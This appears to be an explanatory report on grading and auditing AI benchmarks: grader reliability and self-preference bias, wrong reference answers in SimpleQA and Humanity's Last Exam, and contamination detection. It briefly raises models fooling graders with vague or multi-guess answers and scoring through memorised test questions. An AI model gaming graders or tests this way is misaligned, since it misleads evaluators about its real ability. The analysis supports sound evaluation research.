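| Multiple choice | A choice between listed options | Rewards guessing and elimination, and never shows an invented answer |
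| Exact match | A number, a letter or a fixed name | Rejects correct answers in different words |
| A model with a reference answer | Short answers in any wording | Struggles with hedges and near misses, and repeats any mistake in the reference |
| A model with a rubric | Long answers with several requirements | Misjudges vague criteria and can miss errors the rubric does not anticipate |
| A human expert | Anything within the expert's field | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

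For a few open tasks, such as designing primers, a verifier function can check the answer by computation.

### What multiple choice hides

Options can give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, no question |
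|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro test general academic knowledge. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for it, and these may be easy to tell from the original answer. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to choose answers without seeing the question, so their figures don't show that other models ignore it, but they do show that a correct choice is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

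A model can also use the answer options to detect its own mistakes. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a bioengineering benchmark from 22 research groups, includes a question about how much more DNA one sample contained than another at the start of a PCR run. PCR doubles the DNA in each cycle, and one sample reaches a set level about six cycles earlier, so it began with about 2⁶ = 64 times as much. The options are 4, 8, 64 and 256. A model that misreads the gap as five cycles will calculate 32, see that it is not an option and try again. Without options, it would have answered 32. Chandak and colleagues found that models often rework a problem this way when their first answer is not on the list.

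The same study also tested models on GPQA Diamond without the options, using the 126 questions that two people judged specific enough to have a single answer. Scores fell by more than 20%, the best model reached only 60%, and the models' ranking changed. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that a saturated multiple-choice test may become useful again as a free-text test.

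### Why similar wording is not correctness

One way to learn more from a multiple-choice test is to ask the model to explain its answers. In BioEVAL, experts explained why each option was right or wrong, and the models had to do the same after choosing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 90% of the 359 questions correctly. But the most accurate models' explanations typically scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the experts' explanations, where 1 is the most similar.

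It is tempting to conclude that the models chose the right answers for the wrong reasons, but the measure can't support this. A program calculates it in these steps:

1. It splits both explanations into sentences and converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It matches each sentence with the closest one in the other explanation. This gives a precision, P (how well the model's sentences match the expert's), and a coverage, C (how well the expert's sentences match the model's).
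3. A second program estimates the probability, K, that matched sentences contradict each other.

similarity = 2PC / (P + C) × (1 − K)

If the expert writes that one sample had 64 times more DNA and the model writes 46 times, the similarity may be high despite the wrong number because the sentences are nearly identical. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the measure largely misses errors in numbers and in the direction of an effect, and that it treats an invented claim as neutral if the expert's text does not mention the subject. They have not validated the measure against human judgments. A correct explanation can also score badly because it is longer than the expert's or makes a different valid point.

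The same problem affects another part of BioEVAL, in which models write abstracts for 218 papers. The highest average similarity to the real abstracts in any field was 0.72. Ye and colleagues also compared the real abstracts of different papers with each other, and found an average similarity of 0.22 for papers from different fields and 0.43 for papers on the same research question. An accurate abstract of a different paper on the same research question could therefore score 0.43, so the score mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject.

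### Comparing a response with a reference answer

Exact matching avoids this problem but is too strict for most free text, because it would reject "Sasha and Malia" if the reference answer were "Malia and Sasha". A language model can grade the two as equivalent.

Chandak and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps a grader. They used mathematics problems whose free-text answers software could check, and measured each grader's agreement with the software on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. Results on the multiple-choice version of the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the software's grading of the free-text answers.

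Recognising a match is much easier than solving the problem, so a weak grader can mark a stronger model's answers. However, the method needs questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their multiple-choice questions because these depended on the options or had several good answers. They also did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for instance by giving a vague answer.

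SimpleQA uses a version of ChatGPT to grade answers. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses that it had graded as correct, 100 as incorrect and 100 as not attempted, and disagreed with two of the 300 grades. If the sample is representative, the grader's error rate is probably below 2.5%.

The grader looked less reliable in another of their checks, in which a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of the answers incorrect, but 15 of those were right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of the ones marked incorrect. When more of the answers are right, the grader's mistakes can make up a larger share of the recorded errors.

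### Hard cases in SimpleQA

To find responses that confuse the grader, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times, at a setting that makes its verdicts vary. They then read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most. These cases illustrate the patterns they found:

| Pattern | Question | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 |
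| Near-miss number | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? | 200 | Three a minute, or 180 an hour |
| No record found | What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | The model could not find such a player |
| Hedge | How many years did Burt work in his department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | The series does not give an exact number, but it was a long time |

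In the first two cases, the grader was inconsistent about whether the answer was correct. In the others, it was inconsistent about whether the model had attempted an answer. The last two responses are hard to grade because they sound like admissions of ignorance but partly attribute the missing answer to a lack of available information. Telling users that a fact is not on record may misinform them.

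Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions for SimpleQA Verified. The grader now ignores additions to the direct answer unless they contradict the reference. The instructions also include more examples of abstentions, including a statement that no information can be found. A flat denial, such as "Barack Obama does not have any children", is still graded as incorrect.

For numbers, the reference answer now includes an acceptable range. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282 and the range is 8,199 to 8,365. A response of 8,333 is therefore correct under the new instructions, though it was incorrect under the old ones. The new method can also be stricter. The old instructions accepted 115,000 for a reference answer of 120,000, but in the new version of that example the range starts at 118,000.

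The treatment of hedged answers also changed. Suppose a model is asked to name Obama's children and replies that they may be Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, without choosing between them.

| | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A wrong suggestion counts as an error, even with a hedge | A list of candidates without a choice counts as an abstention |
| Grade | Incorrect | Not attempted |
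| Effect on a net score | −1 | 0 |

The two rules give the same accuracy but different numbers of wrong answers. The newer rule fits the definition of hallucination better, because the model did not state any of the names confidently. However, it also lets a model avoid a penalty by listing several guesses. If the model had added that Malia and Sasha were the most likely, its answer would be graded correct under the newer rule.

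### Marking with a rubric

A longer answer can meet some requirements and fail others, so benchmark makers often use rubrics. In FACTS Multimodal, the grader checks that an answer about an image covers the essential facts and contains no contradiction. One response about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white text inside the mural. According to the rubric, her name is in black text below the mural.

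Cheng and colleagues compared the grader's verdicts with those of human annotators. They report macro F1, the average of two scores, one for passes and one for failures, that each combine precision and recall. Verdicts decided by coin toss would score about 50.

| | Covers the essential facts | Has no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Share of humans' passes that the grader also passed | 64% | 82% |
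| Share of humans' failures that the grader also failed | 83% | 78% |

These graders are much less reliable than those for short answers. The published figures imply that the annotators passed about 56% of responses for coverage, while the grader passed only about 44%. The 46.9% accuracy reported for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may therefore be too low. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is less than a point, which is too small to be meaningful with a grader this unreliable.

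HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for medical chatbots, is much larger, with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*). The grader decides whether a response meets each criterion without seeing how many points the criterion is worth. Some criteria are negative, so a response that meets them loses points.

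A single verdict can change a response's score substantially. In a simplified example, a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 8 points for advising an ambulance, 2 points for plain language, and −6 for suggesting rest first. A response that does all three earns 4 of the 10 available points. If the grader overlooks the advice to rest, the response earns all 10. Accuracy is relatively easy to judge from a criterion, but HealthBench also covers subjective matters such as tone.

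### Human experts

A person who knows the subject can find errors that no rubric covers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who is not widely known, asked models for his own biography and checked every claim himself. Some models credited him with awards he had never won, and one named the wrong doctoral supervisor.

His table lists 33 models, of which 13 made no errors and the worst made at least ten. But he didn't adjust the error counts for length, and the longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest, which GPT-5 nano wrote without errors. As with FActScore, a model can do better by writing less. Results for one person also do not give a general hallucination rate.

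Monperrus then tested whether models could check the biographies. He gave five models a list of every false claim he had found across the biographies and asked which ones each biography contained. F1 ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro recognised the listed errors very well, but this method cannot find errors that are not on the list. Gemini 3 Pro had also made four errors when it wrote his biography.

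Experts are less certain when they grade answers about things outside their own lives. The annotators who marked GPQA Diamond answers for Chandak and colleagues could not verify most of the science and had to compare each response with the reference answer, so their grades could only be as good as the reference. On open-ended questions, even knowledgeable people disagree about which answer is better. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), researchers compared 400 pairs of responses, and the two whose labels were kept agreed on only 66.5% of them.

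### Bias in graders

A grader's mistakes do more damage when they favour particular models. The most studied example is a model's preference for its own answers. This is difficult to measure, because a good model may rate its answers highly for a good reason. *Beyond the Surface*, one of several papers to make this point, recommends comparing a model's grades with an independent estimate of quality. (*Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls these estimates "gold judgments".)

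*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared how different graders ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from American doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven rank it 3.5 on average, the model's bias is 1.5 places.

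All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. Telling the graders which model had written each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent it.

A model's preference for its own answers when grading can extend to answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models, with no model grading its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a grader in the same family than from the other graders. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from the same family was easier for graders to predict, and accounting for that shrank the effect by 61%.

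Clear criteria do not remove graders' bias toward their own answers. Pombal and colleagues gave graders requirements that software could verify, such as passing a programming test. GPT-5's verdicts on these tests were right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code of its own as failing code from an unrelated model. A ratio this large can come from low error rates, such as 4% and 0.2%. On HealthBench, where most of the criteria leave more room for opinion, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel. The largest distortion for any model was 10 points. The bias was especially strong on negative criteria.

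Studies disagree on whether models favour their own answers when grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for models of the same family among those it tested. Chandak and colleagues, who compared only three graders, saw no evidence of self-preference when graders had a reference answer. This suggests that short-answer tests such as SimpleQA, which provide one, are less prone to this bias than tests that don't.

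The length and order of answers can also influence a grader. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers received high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, graders chose the better of two answers, and when they saw the same pair in reverse order, they chose a different winner 55.4% of the time.

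The evidence that a confident tone sways graders is weaker. Ansari and colleagues warn that a medical answer may sound confident and correct yet be incomplete, but they did not vary tone on its own. A direct test would give graders the same answer with and without hedges. If graders favor confident wording, hallucination benchmarks would reward the confident errors they are supposed to detect.

These biases can change rankings. When Awuni and colleagues changed which model families were on a panel of graders, the outcomes of 18.5% of the comparisons between answers changed relative to a balanced panel. In K-Bench, whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 ranked higher depended on which model did the grading.

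### When a 3% error matters

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, and Model A really gets 62% right and Model B 60%. The effect of a 3% grading error depends on how it falls:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 620 | 600 | 20 |
| Grader rejects 3% of both models' correct answers | 601 | 582 | 19 |
| Grader reverses 3% of all its verdicts at random | 613 | 594 | 19 |
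| Grader wrongly rejects 30 of A's answers and none of B's | 590 | 600 | −10 |

The errors nearly cancel out in the second and third rows but reverse the ranking in the last row. The reversal could happen if A tends to add extra information that causes grading errors, or if the grader is from the same model family as B.

Random grading errors cancel only on average, so the number of questions also matters. With 1,000 questions, chance differences in the number of errors typically change the lead by about 8 answers, too few to erase a lead of 20. With 100 questions, the true lead is only 2 answers and the typical change is more than 2, so a small test can put the models in the wrong order even if the grader has no bias.

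### Reducing grading errors

Grading each response several times reduces random errors but not bias. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues average three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can answer "unknown" when it cannot determine whether a response matches the reference. They found that a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking. A single grading model may be adequate for short answers that can be checked against a reference.

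For rubrics and comparisons, a panel of models from several developers is safer. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families, accuracy stayed the same or improved, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. The quality of the graders contributed more to the improvement than their variety did. A panel can agree and still be wrong, because its models can make the same mistake. The panel that Awuni and colleagues used matched the human researchers on only 57.1% of the responses where those researchers agreed with each other.

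Human audits can estimate how often the grader is wrong. To measure a 3% error rate to within one percentage point, people would need to check about 1,100 randomly chosen responses. They should check each model's responses separately, because an average across all models would hide the kind of bias in the table's last row. Concentrating on responses where graders disagree, as Haas and colleagues did, is an efficient way to find bad instructions, but it does not give the overall error rate.

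Publishing the grader's instructions lets outsiders find differences like the one in how SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified treat hedges. Publishing the grader's name and version matters just as much. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 with the same instructions when they compared models' scores on the two benchmarks, so a change of grader cannot explain the differences in scores. But companies eventually withdraw models like GPT-4.1, and then nobody can repeat the grading exactly. Open-weight graders avoid this problem, and Chandak and colleagues found that recent ones, when given a reference answer, were about as consistent with human graders as the humans were with each other.

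## How many reference answers are wrong, and have models seen the questions?

Wrong reference answers usually lower a model's score, because a grader that follows its instructions can still mark a correct response wrong. Contamination, which means that the questions and answers were in the model's training data, raises the score. A published score can therefore be too low or too high.

### SimpleQA's faulty 3%

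The estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty comes from the third trainer, who answered 1,000 of them. After Wei and colleagues discounted the grader's mistakes, 41 of that trainer's answers still failed to match the reference answers. In 13 cases the trainer was at fault, for example by giving only a year when the question asked for the month too. The other 28 exposed problems with the questions, most commonly these:

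- The question is ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that does not specify driving or flying.
- Reputable sources disagree. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.
- More than one answer is right. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in 2014 and again in 2015.

With a sample of 1,000, the true rate of wrong reference answers is probably between 2% and 4%. It could be higher, because the check finds a wrong answer only if the third trainer disagrees with it. The check would miss an error if all three trainers relied on the same mistaken web page.

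A model that knew every fact would therefore score about 97% on SimpleQA, or slightly more if it happened to read some ambiguous questions as the trainers did. Its other answers would count as errors, so its net score would be about 94.

This cap matters for the best current models, though hardly at all for a model that gets 40% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience. If 3% of that benchmark's reference answers were wrong, they would account for up to a quarter of the model's apparent errors.

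Haas and colleagues removed 12% of questions over conflicting sources when they built SimpleQA Verified. That is four times the original estimate, but the two figures measure different things, because a reference answer can be right even if some source contradicts it. They had also favoured difficult questions in the earlier steps, which tends to raise the proportion of faulty ones.

Repairs to the benchmark raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.4 points. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers added 1.9 points, and removing questions and correcting answers added the rest. The repairs also included fixing dates that were more or less precise than the question required, and replacing or removing bad source links, one of which led to an NFT.

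### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Expert questions are harder to check, and more of them turn out to be disputed. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. As Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, describes it, FutureHouse used its literature agent, Crow, together with independent specialists, and sorted the official answers roughly as follows:

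| Verdict on the official answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research directly contradicts it | 30% |
| Research supports it | 50% |
| It depends on interpretation | 20% |

FutureHouse's own figure for the first row was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. It covers about an eighth of the exam and excludes the mathematics questions, which make up the largest part.

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not appear in published lists of the noble gases found on Earth.

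Another question asks how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. They found slides online that could mislead a reader into answering "one hour", and reported that AI research tools often make this mistake. A model that reads the standard correctly therefore loses the mark.

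The Decoder's headline, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, slightly overstates the audit, which found that these answers conflict with published research. Such a conflict is strong evidence against an answer, but papers can be wrong too, and contributors to the exam could draw on unpublished work. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that its experts and software had validated.

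The organisers responded with their own review. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the public exam. The 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They add that experts often disagree about complex questions, especially in medicine.

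The number of questions flagged as wrong can depend heavily on how many reviewers must dispute an answer. Suppose three reviewers check a sound answer, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly disputing it. The answer will be flagged 27% of the time if one objection is enough, but only 3% of the time if a majority must object. However, a majority rule will miss a wrong answer if only one reviewer knows enough to spot the mistake.

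Questions on which qualified experts disagree do not meet the requirement that contributors write questions with unambiguous answers, although the organisers reasonably argue that not every disputed answer is wrong. Even by the organisers' figures, nearly one in five biology, chemistry and health questions is unreliable, so a gap of a few points between two models' biology scores means very little.

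### Why hard questions have more wrong answers

Ríos traces the high error rate to the exam's rule of accepting only questions that leading models failed. As with SimpleQA, such a filter raises the share of questions whose reference answers are wrong.

If models fail every question with a wrong answer, w is the share of such questions among the submissions, and f is the share of sound questions that models fail, then

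faulty share after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w) × f)

For example, if 50 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong answer and models fail 20% of the sound ones, an error rate of 5% becomes 21%. The better the models are, the worse this gets:

| Sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
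| 5% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

A filter that worked well enough with 2024 models could therefore produce a set in which half the items are faulty if used unchanged with much stronger models.

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made over 70,000 attempts at writing questions, and models failed about 13,000 of them. If every question with a wrong reference answer got through, mistakes in only 3% of the attempts would have been enough to make 18% of those 13,000 faulty. Reviewers, who could skip any check that took over five minutes, were unlikely to catch all the mistakes. The prizes for questions that models failed may also have encouraged trick questions, such as the one about oganesson.

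### Repairing the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Their procedure had two stages:

1. Outside specialists judged the question, the official answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times. Zhai and colleagues then approved a question only if they saw no problem with its wording or its answer.
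2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to faulty questions, without changing what each question was meant to test. Models suggested further repairs, and Zhai and colleagues decided on the final version.

The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, so they published those separately with notes on the expertise needed to resolve them.

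Many revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score, so these totals do not mean that only 668 official answers were right. The published scores imply that Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer in about 26% of the text-only questions. (Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions, and 7.8 is 26% of 29.9.) Some of these changes only corrected notation.

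Of the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage, more than 92% had valid wording, but 38% had a wrong answer. If biology and medicine questions failed the first stage as often as the rest of the exam, about 28% of all answers in the field were wrong. That is close to FutureHouse's figure, which also covered chemistry.

The repairs raised every model's score:

| Text-only questions | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
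|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The order of the models did not change, so the original exam ranked them reasonably well even though it understated what they knew. The gaps between them changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7 points to 5.

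Wrong reference answers had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. When a model gives a correct response with high confidence and it is marked wrong, the calibration error rises. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the repairs.

The table shows that, after repair, the changed questions were easier than the rest of the exam, especially for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right but only 29% of the whole exam. One possible explanation is that many of these questions passed the original filter only because their answers were wrong. But the repairs may also have favoured the answers that models give, because Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections. Experts could test how much of the gain is real by repairing the same questions without seeing any model's responses.

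Some repairs are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each token. The task is to say what share of tokens the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the test might defend the original.

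The exam's organisers have also made a repaired version, HLE-Diamond (2026), which Artificial Analysis describes as a refined set of 1,000 questions, built with input from research communities and split equally between reasoning and knowledge. It has replaced the original in the Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the original "Legacy".

Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis used the 2,158 text-only questions from the original, while 272 of HLE-Diamond's questions include an image. Models that cannot process images receive the text alone and are still graded on all 1,000 questions. Such a model would score 72.8% if it missed all 272 image questions and answered the rest correctly.

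### Wrong answers in GPQA

GPQA Diamond should have fewer wrong reference answers, because its makers kept only questions on which specialists chose the official answer. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong official answer, and a specialist independently picks the official answer to 10% of those questions and 65% of the rest. If two specialists must both pick it, only about 0.1% of the questions that pass will have a wrong answer. The real share is probably higher, because specialists can share a misconception and because choosing questions that non-experts fail favors questions with wrong official answers.

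Models' scores now provide a rough upper limit on the number of faulty questions. GPT-6 Astra missed about seven of the 198 questions, so no more than about seven (4%) can be faulty, unless it agreed with some wrong reference answers by luck, through a shared misconception or from memory. This also means the remaining differences between the best models could come largely from faulty questions.

The larger GPQA sets did not go through the same selection, so wrong answers are probably more common in them.

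### How contamination happens and how to detect it

Developers train models on text collected from the web, where the questions in public benchmarks are posted. Copies spread to forums, papers and code repositories, often with the answers, so a developer can train on a benchmark without intending to. A model with web search may also find a published answer during the test.

A developer can gain an unfair advantage on a public benchmark without training on its questions. If it tries 20 ways of training a model and keeps the one that scores best on the benchmark, it will tend to favour whatever suits those questions. Haas and colleagues raise this concern about SimpleQA, whose repetitive questions made it hard to tell whether a model had better recall or had adapted to the benchmark's quirks.

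Each of the usual methods for detecting contamination has a gap:

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Search the training text for the questions | Paraphrases and translations; outsiders usually cannot see the text |
| Give the model half a question and see whether it completes it word for word | A model that remembers the answer but not the wording |
| Reword the question or reorder its options, and see whether the score falls | A model that learned the answer well enough to recognise it in any form |
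| Compare scores on public and private questions | Leaks that affect both sets |

Wrong reference answers can also help show whether a model has seen the questions. Few models would conclude on their own that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth, so one that confidently gives this answer may have seen the exam. The ampoule question is less useful as evidence because a model could have learned "one hour" from the misleading slides.

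Benchmark makers can also put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file that contains their questions. Developers can then find and exclude those files before training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on at least one of those files. The method depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string.

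A private split is a stronger defence. Humanity's Last Exam has one to measure how far models have adapted to the public questions. If a model has memorised 20% of the public questions and can answer half of the others, it will score 60% on the public set and 50% on the private one. But private questions are not perfectly secret, because testing a company's model normally means sending them to that company's servers.

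Keeping questions private also makes wrong answers harder to find. FutureHouse and Zhai and colleagues could audit Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions were public. The makers of a private benchmark could let outside experts inspect a random sample in confidence, which would give readers an estimate of the error rate while keeping the questions private.

Correcting a public exam does not undo contamination. The questions in *HLE-Verified* have been online since 2025. If the corrected answers enter training data, a model that memorises them will score higher than one that memorised the original answers.

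New questions avoid this problem for a while. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, continually collects new problems from coding contests. Phan and colleagues introduced HLE-Rolling, a version of their exam meant to change after release. But nobody has had time to find the mistakes in new questions, and scores from different months may not be comparable.

### What a correlation of 0.991 rules out

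AA-Omniscience v1.1, released in October 2026, combines several of these defences. It adds new questions, corrects others and keeps most of the set private. The corrections matter more than before because removing questions that most models answer correctly leaves a larger share of faulty ones.

Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

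The correlation and the average difference rule out different problems. If every model had gained 10 points from seeing the public questions, the correlation would still be high, but the average difference would reveal the gain. The correlation would fall if half the models had gained 10 points and the other half had lost 10, even though the average difference would be zero. Together, the results show that the public sample is about as hard as the private set and ranks models in nearly the same order, so researchers can use the public questions for their own experiments with some confidence.

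The results are weak evidence about any single model. If net scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across models, a correlation of 0.991 would mean that a model's two scores typically differed by about 3 points. If one of the 86 models had gained 10 points by memorising the public questions, the correlation would have fallen only from about 0.992 to 0.991, and the average difference would have changed by 0.1 points. Detecting such a model requires comparing its two scores.

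The timing is a more serious limitation. Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it released v1.1, after removing the questions published with the first version. Developers had had almost no time to train on the new public sample, so the two scores should have matched even if every developer trained on whatever it could find. The comparison also would not detect a leak that affected public and private questions equally, for example through the servers on which companies had run the first version. Nor would it detect wrong reference answers, which would lower both scores.

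The October figures are more useful as a baseline. Once developers release models trained on text collected after that date, Artificial Analysis can repeat the comparison. If a new model scores well above the old pattern on the public questions but not on the private ones, its training data probably included the public questions.
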